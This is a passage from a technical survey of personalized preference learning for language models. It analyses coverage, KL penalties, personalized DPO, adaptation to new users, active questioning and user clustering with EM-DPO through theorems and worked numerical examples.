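where $\varepsilon_i$ is the largest error on logged pairs of any reward in the set. The chosen policy's own coverage has dropped out. If the learner had simply maximized the fitted reward, the bound would have a second term for how much the fit overvalues $\hat\pi$, and we would need coverage of every policy that training might pick. In the opening example, that second term is the whole loss.

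The same inequality holds with any policy as the target, not just the user's best one. The pessimistic policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well, even when the log barely covers what the user wants most.

For a language model, however, nobody can carry out these steps exactly. The confidence set contains every setting of the network that fits the user's comparisons about equally well. There is no formula for the least favourable setting, so the learner would have to search for it again for every candidate policy and every user. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly with neural networks, and point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning. A limited version looks feasible if a developer treats the $k$ shared features as known. Each user's matrix $\Sigma$ is then only $k \times k$, and ranking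 a handful of generated responses by their score minus the uncertainty term takes little computation, but this ignores errors in the features.

Park and colleagues drop pessimism when they assign users to clusters. Pessimism would require a confidence set for every possible assignment, because it is uncertain which cluster each user belongs to. They instead assume that the coefficient is bounded for every policy and every user. That is a strong assumption for text, because the bound must hold even for a policy that always gives the rarest response in the log.

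### What the penalty does to coverage

Developers already restrain the policy in another way, by penalizing it for moving away from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues say that their analysis gives a theoretical reason for this penalty, because it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. The penalized optimum reweights the reference policy's responses by $\exp(r/\tau)$, so the ratio of new to old probability is at most $\exp(R/\tau)$, where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest reward. If the first response in each logged pair comes from the reference policy, every policy of this form has a coefficient of at most $\exp(R/2\tau)$.

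The developer can then maximize the fitted reward without a confidence set, and the loss in the penalized objective is at most $2\exp(R/2\tau)$ times the reward error on logged pairs. With $R = 2$, the exponential is about 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$.

A strong penalty gives good coverage largely by keeping each user's policy close to the reference policy. The table compares two users whose reward for their favourite style is 2 higher than for any other style. The reference policy uses one user's favourite style half the time and the other's 1% of the time.

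| $\tau$ | Style used when the reference share is 50% | Coefficient at most | Style used when the reference share is 1% | Coefficient at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1.3 | 7% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.4 | 36% | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | more than 99.9% | 1.4 | 97% | 9.8 |

At $\tau = 1$, the user with common tastes loses 0.24 per response compared with always getting their favourite style, and the user with rare tastes loses 1.86, although both know equally well what they want. Because the objective penalizes departure from the reference policy, the optimal policy in a theorem about that objective gives the second user their favourite style only 7% of the time.

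Pessimism's uncertainty term shrinks as a user makes more comparisons, but the penalty stays the same unless the developer lowers $\tau$. If the developer adds many casual responses to the log, a pessimistic learner becomes more likely to use them, while the penalty still discourages them because they are rare under the reference policy. If the logged responses come from other models, a policy close to the reference may still produce responses that the log doesn't cover.

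### Training on user-labelled comparisons directly

Personalized DPO skips the separate reward model. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give each user an embedding, a short sequence of learned vectors that the model receives before the prompt, and train these vectors together with the language model. In one version, a user's embedding is a common embedding plus a personal offset. With ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, each offset has 40,960 numbers. In another, each embedding is a weighted combination of $K$ shared ones, so a user has only $K$ weights. This second version resembles Park and colleagues' setting, in which users weight the same $k$ features differently. But the reward there is linear in the user's weights, and a language model's output is not linear in its embeddings.

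For a comparison in which user $i$ preferred $y$ to $y'$, the loss is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(h_i) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(h_0), \qquad h_u = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}.$$

The first term uses the user's own embedding, and the second uses a generic embedding trained on all comparisons. The number $h_i$ is the reward difference that the policy implies for user $i$.

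This method converges to every user's penalized optimum if the network can represent all of these optima, training finds the exact minimum, and each user supplies unlimited comparisons of all the responses that the reference policy can produce. Then $h_i$ matches the user's true reward differences, and the policy is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r_i/\tau)$. With such a flexible network, the generic term doesn't change this result for any $\alpha$ above zero.

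Li and colleagues do not prove a convergence rate for the realistic case. Their two lemmas cover pooled training, and their evidence for the personalized loss is experimental. In one test, GPT-4 simulated six users with different preferences, such as for concise or unfriendly answers. On 50 instructions, responses from personalized DPO beat those from pooled DPO 91% of the time on average, and beat those from the starting model, prompted with the user's preference, 70% of the time. On PRISM, with GPT-4o as the judge, the personalized versions won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons against pooled DPO, with ties counted as wins for both sides. These results suggest that the embeddings capture something about users, but they do not show how fast the error falls with $n$. Park and colleagues also give no theorem for their DPO version of clustering.

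The missing theorem would have to address coverage, because the loss depends only on logged responses. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, and a user's log compares only A and B. With $\tau = 1$ and a reward for A that is 1 higher than for B, the loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10% for A, B and C achieve this, and so do 7%, 3% and 90%, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.10 in the first case and 1.77 in the second. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty would penalize the second policy more. In DPO, the reference policy appears in the formula but does not limit the probability of unlogged responses, so the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

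Consistent choices weaken the penalty even for logged responses. If a user picked A over B every time, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, whatever the value of $\tau$. Such consistency is common with little data. For example, a user who prefers A with probability 0.7 has a 17% chance of picking it five times out of five.

Both effects may have played a part in another of Li and colleagues' experiments. They relabelled ten annotators' summary comparisons so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After training, the model produced empty summaries for those three, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as correct extrapolation, and it is optimal for the simulated rule. But a person who picks the shorter of two summaries is unlikely to want an empty one, and that person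 could make the same choices in the training data as the simulated annotator. A pessimistic learner with a flexible class of rewards would have avoided empty summaries, because some reward that fits the comparisons equally well gives empty summaries a very low score. If the class contained only linear functions of length, even the pessimistic learner would have produced empty summaries.

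## Adding a new user from a few comparisons

A deployed system gets new users who made none of the comparisons in its training data. Refitting the whole reward model for each of them would take a lot of computation, and ten comparisons from a new user add almost nothing to what thousands of earlier users have already provided about the shared features. Park and colleagues therefore split the learning into two stages. The learner first fits the shared features and all earlier users' weights jointly. When a new user arrives, it freezes the features and fits only that user's $k$ weights, say eight numbers instead of 4,096. It then chooses a policy pessimistically, as it does for earlier users.

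Newer methods still use this procedure. *PerSPL* (2026) fits a linear map on 4,096 raw features. For each unseen user, it copies and freezes the map and fits only that user's weights. Lee and colleagues replace the second fit with an encoder, a trained network that infers the new user's weights from a few of their comparisons.

### The inherited error

Theorem 3.2 of Park and colleagues bounds how much reward the newcomer loses compared with a target policy. They give everyone the same number of comparisons, but note that their results extend to unequal numbers. If the newcomer makes $n_0$ comparisons and each of the $N$ earlier users made $n$, the bound is, up to constants,

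$$C_0\sqrt{\frac{k\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{Nn} + \frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{n_0} + \lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the newcomer's coverage coefficient and $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number for the earlier users' rewards. The first term is the error in the frozen features. It depends only on the earlier users' data, so the newcomer's comparisons cannot reduce it. The second term is the error in the newcomer's own weights, which shrinks as they make more comparisons. The published statement sets $n_0 = n$, so both terms shrink together and this difference is hard to see.

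For linear features, $\log\mathcal{N}$ is about $k(d+N)$, up to a logarithmic factor. The table gives the square root for $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 8$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 comparisons from each earlier user, ignoring constants and the $\lambda$ term.

| Newcomer's comparisons | 1,000 earlier users | 100,000 earlier users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
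| Unlimited | 0.57 | 0.26 |

With a thousand earlier users, the newcomer gains little after the first 50 comparisons. Recruiting more users would lower the bound, but even an unlimited number would leave the last entry at 0.25, because the covering number also counts each earlier user's own weights. Lowering the bound further requires more comparisons per earlier user.

Park and colleagues omit the proof because it follows the one for earlier users. That proof shows that, after a suitable rotation, the squared distance between the learned and true feature differences is at most proportional to $k\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/(NnB^2)$ for every pair of responses. Multiplying by the new user's weights, whose squared length is at most $B^2$, gives the first term. The argument also requires the new user's true reward to be a weighted sum of the same $k$ features, although the theorem does not list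 this condition, called realizability, among its assumptions.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) gives a similarly split bound for language models that adapt to each user through a short code. One part measures how well the shared parameters can express what the user wants, and another measures the error in estimating the code. The bound also depends on how far the fit has progressed, because the analysis covers a limited number of training steps.

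### A feature that earlier users ignored

The first term is small only if the earlier users were diverse. Park and colleagues require that, for every direction in the $k$-dimensional feature space, the users' average squared weight in that direction be at least a constant divided by $k$. This condition is partly unnecessary for predicting the earlier users' choices, because a feature that none of them values doesn't affect those choices. It matters more for a new user, who may value that feature.

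Suppose responses differ in formality and humour, and all earlier users care only about formality. Their choices then don't help the learner find a feature for humour. If the learner fits two features anyway, the second can be almost any direction in the 4,096 raw dimensions, because every earlier user gives it zero weight. Assume it is unrelated to humour.

A newcomer now gives formality a weight of 1 and humour a weight of 2. In each comparison, one response is more formal by 1 and one is funnier by 1, and half the time these are the same response. When the more formal response is also funnier, its reward is higher by 3 and the newcomer picks it 95% of the time. When the other response is funnier, the more formal one has a reward lower by 1 and the newcomer picks it 27% of the time. Overall, the more formal response wins 61% of comparisons, so the fit gives formality a weight of $\log(0.61/0.39)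 \approx 0.45$ and always ranks the more formal response first, which is wrong for half of all pairs. More comparisons would make the estimate of 0.45 more precise but would not correct these rankings.

A feature that few earlier users value causes a milder version of the same problem. If 1% of them give humour a weight of 1 and the rest give it zero, the squared error in the humour feature can be 1, as large as the difference in humour between two responses, even when the average squared reward error across users is only 0.01. The diversity condition limits this magnification to a factor proportional to $k$, which is where the $k$ in front of the logarithm in the first term comes from.

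### Ideal points and prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe users by what they would like best. In one version of their model, each user $i$ has an ideal point $a_i$, and a response has a higher reward the closer it is to that point:

$$r_i(y) = -\|f(y) - f(a_i)\|^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

All users share the map $f$ and the $k$ prototypes $p_j$, which are typical ideal points that the learner estimates from everyone's comparisons. A user's mixing weights $w_{ij}$ determine where their ideal point lies among the prototypes. For a new user, the learner keeps $f$ and the prototypes fixed and fits only these weights.

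The theory covers linear maps $f(y) = Ay$. With $M = A^\top A$, expanding the square gives

$$r_i(y) = -y^\top M y + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\big(2y^\top M p_j\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is a reward common to all users, and the sum is a weighted combination of $k$ shared features. This is therefore close to the reward model in Theorem 3.2, except that the mixing weights must be nonnegative and add up to one.

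Chen and colleagues bound the excess prediction loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, for pairs drawn at random from the unit sphere. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + kd + kN}{Nn}} \;\text{ for earlier users}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{d^2 + dk^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \;\text{ for new users}.$$

Once there are at least about $d^2$ earlier users (about 17 million for 4,096 features), the first bound becomes $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the number of comparisons a new user needs grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $d$. The second bound has the same two parts as Theorem 3.2. With eight prototypes and 4,096 features, its inherited part stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until there are about 17 million earlier users. With 64 features, the threshold is about 8,200.

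The inherited part here shrinks only as the number of earlier users grows, however many comparisons each of them makes. Chen and colleagues assume that earlier and new users come from the same population, and asking the same people more questions does not reveal what kinds of people are missing from the sample. They also average the loss over new users and compare it with that of the best possible $k$ prototypes. This removes the need for a diversity condition but weakens the guarantee for individuals. If one person in 10,000 cares about humour, leaving humour out of the prototypes adds almost nothing to the average loss, but that person may get bad predictions indefinitely.

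Restricting the weights creates another error that more comparisons cannot remove. Suppose the two prototypes have ideal lengths of 100 and 300 words, and a newcomer's ideal is 500. The closest mixture is 300, so the model wrongly predicts that the newcomer prefers 350 words to 450. Weights of −1 and 2 would put the ideal point at 500, but the model does not allow them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails for people outside the range of the prototypes, and suggest updating the prototypes as new users arrive. *PerSPL* has a similar restriction, because its reward for each user is a weighted average of the learned rewards.

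In the test on summaries relabelled by length, ten comparisons per new user were enough for 92% accuracy. However, the test had only two kinds of user and two prototypes, so the learner had to estimate just one number per person.

### Inferring a reward from examples in the input

A trained model can also skip the second fit and infer the reward directly from the newcomer's comparisons, which it receives as part of its input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* analyses this for linear rewards with known features and a transformer with a single simplified attention layer. Let $z_j$ be the feature difference in the newcomer's $j$-th comparison, and let $o_j$ be 1 or −1 depending on which response they chose. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the model predicts a reward difference of

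$$\hat\mu^\top U z, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0} o_j z_j.$$

The matrix $U$ is learned from many other users and stays fixed, so the model in effect averages the new user's choices and multiplies the result by $U$ to get that user's weights.

The paper proves that training has a single best $U$, but that this $U$ makes wrong predictions for some people even after unlimited training and examples. For a person with weights $\theta$, the average $\hat\mu$ converges to $\mathbb{E}[\tanh(z^\top\theta/2)\,z]$. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out for strong preferences, and multiplying by the same matrix $U$ cannot undo this for everyone.

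Suppose each person in the population gives one of two features a weight of 4 and the other a weight of 1, with either sign, and each comparison changes one feature by 1. The best $U$ is a compromise that leads the model to estimate the 4 as 2.9 and the 1 as 1.4. If a response is better by 1 on the feature with weight 4 and worse by 3 on the other, the person's reward for it is higher by 1, but the model predicts that it is lower by 1.3.

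The theorem covers only one layer with a fixed matrix, so the paper's conclusion that adaptation from binary choices is impossible even for expressive transformers is too strong. Ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover the weights 4 and 1, since choice frequencies reflect the strength of preferences.

The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to fast decisions. If the reward difference is $\Delta$, the average choice (coded as 1 or −1) is $\tanh(\Delta/2)$ and the average time is $\tanh(\Delta/2)/(2\Delta)$. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives $2\Delta$, which is linear in the weights, so a single matrix can decode it for everyone.

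With response times, the mean squared error of the prediction is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per input during training and $s$ is the number of people with identical rewards whose choices and times the learner averages for each comparison. The newcomer can have any weights, including ones unlike those of the training population. But that population's weights must vary in every direction, much as in Park and colleagues' diversity condition. If everyone in training ignored humour, the loss would not determine how $U$ should decode a preference for it. The bound does not depend on the number of earlier users because the training objective already averages over the whole population.

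The $1/s$ term seriously limits the theorem's use for personalization. A single new user who answers each question once has $s = 1$, so the bound never approaches zero. The theorem proves convergence for a new type of user, provided that many people of that type answer the same questions.

In a simulation, training users came from two clusters of weights and new users from a third. Without response times, the simplified transformer's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar types of user to 78% on the new type, and that of GPT-2, a small language model, fell from 93% to 69%. With response times, accuracy on the new type was 89% for the simplified transformer and 88% for GPT-2, although accuracy on familiar types dropped slightly. In a dataset of 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on held-out people from 58% to 61% with four examples and from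 63% to 71% with 16. GPT-2's drop without response times is consistent with the theorem, but models often do worse on unfamiliar inputs for other reasons. Response times may also be hard to collect reliably, according to the paper. For long chatbot answers, much of the measured time would probably be reading time.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The error in a newcomer's weights depends on which comparisons they make as well as how many. Suppose random pairs always differ in one feature, but only one pair in ten also differs in a second. Of 40 random comparisons, about four provide information about the second weight. A learner that chose pairs differing in a single feature could have four comparisons for each feature after eight questions. With chosen pairs, the error still falls as $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, but with a smaller constant.

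Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, choose comparisons by a rule of this kind. After each answer, the learner refits the weights $\hat\theta$ and looks for the pair whose feature difference $z$ maximizes

$$z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \sum_j \sigma'(\hat\theta^\top z_j)\, z_j z_j^\top + \beta I.$$

The sum runs over past questions, and $\beta$ is a small regularization constant. $H$ is large in directions those questions covered, so the rule selects the direction they covered least. A language model then generates two responses that differ in roughly this direction.

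Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true weights lie in the confidence set this rule is based on. The radius of the set contains a factor of $e^k$, which is about 3,000 for eight features. The factor is the same for all pairs, so it does not change which pair the rule selects, but it makes the set far too large to certify accurate weights after a few questions. They do not prove that the rule saves questions, but in their experiment 15 chosen comparisons gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. Language models had at least partly simulated the preferences in that experiment.

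The rule may also depend only weakly on the user's answers. Answers affect $H$ only through $\sigma'$, which falls from 0.25 to just 0.20 as the reward difference rises from 0 to 1. When preferences are mild, two people who answer differently will get nearly the same questions, so a fixed, well-designed questionnaire might achieve much of the saving. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) proposes measuring how often two users who answer the same question differently get different next questions, which could test this.

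Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, do prove a limit on the number of questions. Their method finds the best of $m$ candidate responses to one prompt. In each round, the user compares the current favourite with the response that could beat it by the most under any weights still in the confidence set. The method stops when no response could beat the favourite by more than $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the favourite is then within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate, and the number of questions is at most of order

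$$\Omega m^2\log(\Omega m^2), \qquad \Omega = \frac{S^2\kappa}{\max(\epsilon,\Delta_{\min})^2}\Big(k + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

$S$ caps the length of the user's weights, $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest reward gap between two candidates, and $\kappa$ is large when some choices are nearly certain. With 20 candidates, two features, $S = 3$, $\kappa = 20$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\Delta_{\min} < \epsilon$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 20 million questions, ignoring constants. The theorem guarantees that the questioning ends, but it does not show that choosing questions works better than asking them at random.

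Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge that this version requires too many questions. Their practical version assumes every answer is correct and discards all weights that contradict it. The confidence set then shrinks quickly, but the guarantee no longer applies, because one mistaken answer can eliminate the true weights. If the user's rewards for the two responses in each pair differ by 2, the chance that ten answers are all correct is only 28%.

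Choosing questions by uncertainty also doesn't correct the inherited error, and may hide it. In the formality example, two responses that differ only in humour have nearly identical frozen features, so the rule in Shenfeld and colleagues rates the comparison as uninformative and avoids it. Random questions would sometimes include such pairs, and a developer could notice that the new user picks the funnier response 88% of the time when the model predicts 50%.

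## Grouping users, with and without knowing who they are

Ten comparisons are too few to estimate eight weights well, but they can be enough to tell which of a few groups a user belongs to. Suppose members of one group pick the more formal response 80% of the time and members of another pick it 20% of the time. If a user picks it in eight of ten comparisons, those choices are about 4,000 times as likely to come from a member of the first group as from a member of the second. Learning one reward per group therefore takes less data from each person, and the developer trains only a handful of policies, but everyone in a group gets the same reward.

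### Clustering by likelihood

Park and colleagues keep the shared features from their joint fit and replace the $N$ sets of user weights with $K$ sets of group weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. The learner chooses these to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{g \le K} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_{\theta_g}(o_{ij}),$$

where $o_{ij}$ is user $i$'s $j$-th choice. Each user joins the group whose reward makes their choices most probable, and the learner then trains one policy per group.

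Theorem 3.4 bounds the average loss per user, compared with a target policy for each user. It assumes that the log covers every policy well for every user. Up to constants and a smaller term, the bound is

$$\left(\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n} + \frac{kK\log(n/k)}{n} + \frac{k\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{Nn} + \bar D^2\right)^{1/4}.$$

The third term is the error in the shared features, and $\bar D$ measures how much users disagree with the rest of their group. The first two terms grow with $K$ because the learner can fit more chance patterns when there are more groups. $\bar D$ shrinks as the groups become smaller and more uniform.

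With five groups, ten features and constants set to 1, the second term alone contributes 1.13 at 50 comparisons per user and 0.50 at 5,000. A hundred times as much data cuts it by only a little more than half, and reaching 0.1 would take about 6.7 million comparisons per user. The corresponding term for individual weights, $\sqrt{k/n}$, is 0.45 at 50 comparisons and 0.045 at 5,000.

The fourth root comes from two square roots. Park and colleagues first bound how far the average log-likelihood of the grouped fit can fall below that of separate fits. Apart from the effect of disagreement, this bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, partly because it has to hold for every possible assignment of users to groups. The gap in log-likelihood limits the *squared* error of the reward, so the bound on the reward error scales with the square root of the bound on the gap.

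The bound is probably loose. Its first two terms do not shrink as $N$ grows, although each group's weights are fitted to the comparisons of all its members. We can get a better rate by counting. There are $K^N$ ways to assign $N$ users to $K$ groups, and the logarithm of this number is $N\log K$. The group weights add about $kK$. If users really did fall into $K$ groups with identical rewards and the features were known, Park and colleagues' more general bound on total loss would give an average of about

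$$\sqrt{\frac{\log K + kK/N}{n}},$$

which is 0.18 for a thousand users with 50 comparisons each. In this ideal case, the learner pays $\log K \approx 1.6$ per user for the group assignment instead of $k = 10$ for individual weights.

### Disagreement within groups

Users within a real group differ, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce $\bar D$. Park and colleagues define a user's disagreement as the largest difference, over all rewards in the class, between the average log-likelihood of the user's choices and that of the group's choices. For a single pair of responses, A and B, this is the difference between the user's and the group's probability of choosing A, multiplied by the largest reward difference the class allows.

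Suppose 70% of a group's members choose A with probability 0.8 and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.3. The group chooses A 65% of the time, so its policy serves A. The minority loses 0.85 per response, or an average of 0.25 across the group. If the class caps reward differences at 2, the disagreement $\bar D$ is 0.42, and the error floor in the bound is $\sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$. Because of the square root, halving the floor requires reducing $\bar D$ to a quarter of its value.

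The best number of groups depends on how fast disagreement falls as $K$ grows. The table assumes $\bar D = 1/K$, which is roughly right if users differ along one dimension and the groups divide it evenly. It uses ten features and includes only the second term and the disagreement term.

| Comparisons per user | Best $K$ | Bound at best $K$ | Bound with one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
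| 5,000 | 5 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 500,000 | 21 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

If users differ along all ten features, halving the disagreement takes about $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many groups. Theorem 3.4 assumes something like this, because it requires user diversity across all $k$ features. With $K = 5$ and $k = 10$, the theorem's assumptions imply that some disagreement remains within the groups, since five groups of identical users could span at most five of the ten features.

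Assigning each user to a single group causes another error when $n$ is small. Suppose half of all users pick A with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, and each makes five comparisons. The learner puts everyone who picked A at least three times into one group. Some of them did so by chance, and on average its members picked A 70% of the time. The fitted reward difference is therefore 0.86 instead of 0.41, and correcting it requires more comparisons per user, not more users.

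Park and colleagues tested clustering on summary comparisons from five annotators, each of whom made 5,373. With two groups and a partly trained LLaMA3 8B, the group rewards predicted held-out choices significantly better than a pooled reward did. But with thousands of comparisons per person, individual rewards are also feasible, so this test provides little evidence about users who make only ten comparisons.

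### Hidden groups and anonymous choices

Clustering by likelihood requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that the groups can be impossible to recover if each anonymous user makes only one comparison. Suppose half of the users give formality a weight of 2 and the other half give it a weight of −2. If a user from the first half picks a response with probability $q$, a user from the second half picks it with probability $1-q$, so every pair of responses splits 50/50. Users who are all indifferent would produce the same data, so the two populations can't be distinguished with any number of users or any choice of pairs.

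Near a tie, the logistic function is

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48} + \cdots,$$

with no even powers of $x$ beyond the constant. Averaged over users with linear rewards, single comparisons therefore contain information about the mean weight and the mean cube, but not about the mean square, which would show how much users disagree. In principle, a learner can still recover the average reward from many pairs that differ only slightly. In practice this would take a lot of data, because choices between such similar responses are nearly random.

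Disagreement in pairwise data is also ambiguous because people must choose "A" or "B". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether it reflects lasting differences between people, judgements that neither choice can express, or both.

**Three-way choices.** Asking each user to pick the best of three responses can remove the first ambiguity. If the responses have formality −1, 0 and 1, indifferent users pick each a third of the time. In the divided population, each extreme wins 44% of choices and the middle response only 12%. The three-way version of the logistic function does have even powers, so the choice frequencies also reflect the spread of users' weights. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics by which one choice per user among at least three options determines the entire distribution of weights. The conditions are that:

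- rewards are linear in known features,
- the distribution of weights has no extremely heavy tails,
- the features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero, and
- users' weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The last condition holds if the developer assigns prompts at random. It may fail if people write their own prompts, because what they ask about can depend on what they like. The theorem also assumes infinitely many users and gives no rate, so we cannot use it to work out how many three-way choices a developer needs.

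**Repeated comparisons.** Linking comparisons by the same person also helps, even if that person is unnamed. Shirali and colleagues, for example, use pairs of linked comparisons to estimate how much rewards vary. Suppose each user answers two questions, and in each, one response is more formal than the other by 1. In the divided population, 79% of users choose the more formal response both times or the less formal one both times, compared with 50% of indifferent users.

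Identifying more groups requires more answers from each user. If everyone answers the same question $n$ times, the data provide $n$ independent frequencies, while $K$ groups have $2K-1$ unknowns, which are $K$ choice probabilities and $K-1$ independent sizes. So each user has to answer at least $2K-1$ times, or nine times for five groups. Recovering one person's exact weights takes far more answers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the person's comparisons must vary along all $d$ features, so 4,096 features require at least 4,096 different comparisons.

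### Expectation–maximization

If the data do identify the groups, the learner still has to find them. A standard method is expectation–maximization (EM), which assigns users to groups by probability rather than outright. It tries to maximize the likelihood

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{g=1}^{K} \eta_g \prod_{j=1}^{n} P_g(o_{ij}),$$

where $\eta_g$ is the share of users in group $g$ and $P_g$ is that group's choice probability. Starting from a guess, the learner alternates between two steps:

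1. In the expectation step, it computes the probability $\gamma_{ig}$ that user $i$ belongs to group $g$. This is proportional to $\eta_g \prod_j P_g(o_{ij})$.
2. In the maximization step, it sets $\eta_g$ to the average of $\gamma_{ig}$ over users and refits each group's reward, counting user $i$'s comparisons with weight $\gamma_{ig}$.

EM-DPO, the version by Chidambaram and colleagues, trains one language model per group. It computes choice probabilities from each model's implied reward, and its second step runs direct preference optimization on weighted comparisons. EM-DPO works with two-way or three-way choices.

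Suppose six users compare A with B five times each and pick A 5, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0 times. The learner fits two groups, with initial estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 for their probabilities of picking A. Because the counts and initial estimates are symmetric, the two probabilities continue to sum to 1 as the learner updates them.

| Round | First group's probability of picking A | Probability that a user with four A's is in it | Log-likelihood |
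|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 77% | −19.8 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 96% | −17.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 99.4% | −16.0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 99.6% | −15.9 |

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. With the $\gamma_{ig}$ fixed, the weighted log-likelihood in the second step, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the full log-likelihood and equals it at the current parameters. Raising the bound therefore raises the likelihood by at least as much. For a language model, this guarantee holds only if training improves the weighted objective.

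But the likelihood can stop rising before it reaches its maximum. If both groups start at 0.5 in the example, every user belongs to each group with probability 50%, both refits give 0.5 again, and the log-likelihood stays at −20.8. EM-DPO as written has this problem because it starts with $K$ copies of the same model and equal group sizes. In practice, Chidambaram and colleagues avoid it by starting from groups found by K-means, a simple clustering method. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may converge to a saddle point, and they leave its convergence for large language models to future research.

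How quickly EM separates the groups depends on how different they are. Take two equally common groups that pick A with probability $p$ and $1-p$, a very large number of users, and two fitted groups that start almost identical. Each round multiplies the small difference between the fitted groups by

$$1 + (n-1)(2p-1)^2.$$

With five comparisons per user, the factor is 2.44 at $p = 0.8$ and 1.16 at $p = 0.6$. Over the five rounds that Chidambaram and colleagues run, the difference would grow about 86-fold in the first case (if it stayed small) but only double in the second. With one comparison per user, the factor is exactly 1, so EM makes no progress however different the groups are, which is the same 50/50 ambiguity as before.

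Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between short phrases. For the opposite personalities, EM-DPO's accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices to 58.4% for both with three-way choices. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, three-way choices lowered EM-DPO's accuracy from 65.1% to 63.4%, and pooled DPO beat both at 66.6%, probably because the opposites cancel out in pooled data. The improvement for the opposite personalities fits the theory, but a choice among three options also provides more information than a choice between two, so the test does not isolate the effect of identifiability.

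A second test used 1,500 simulated users from four countries, each answering 32 survey questions. Accuracy averaged over the countries was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for pooled DPO and 74.0% with true country labels. EM-DPO produced larger reward differences between chosen and rejected answers, which the paper interprets as a sign that it found structure within countries. But larger differences can also come from more training, and they barely improved the predictions. Both tests scored each group with whichever trained model suited it best, so the results do not show how well the system would match a user to a model.

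### One policy for several groups

Learning a reward for each group does not mean that each group gets its own policy. A developer may not know which group a user belongs to, or may want to deploy only one model. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns group rewards $r_g$ and then trains a single policy for the group that is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

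Chidambaram and colleagues also combine their group policies into one, but they minimize the largest loss that any group suffers compared with its own best policy. The two rules can lead to very different policies. In the 60/40 case, the majority prefers A by 2 and the minority prefers B by 5. If each group's less preferred response has reward zero and there is no penalty, the first rule serves A 71% of the time, and both groups get 1.43 on average. The second rule serves A 29% of the time, and both groups lose 1.43 on average compared with having separate policies.

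Shirali and colleagues' objection to welfare rules based on the minimum also applies to the first rule, because comparisons don't determine the constant in each group's rewards. It doesn't apply to the second rule, where the constant cancels out. On the simulated survey data, the second rule's largest loss for any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO. These losses are measured against the trained group policies, so they don't reflect any error in the groups themselves.

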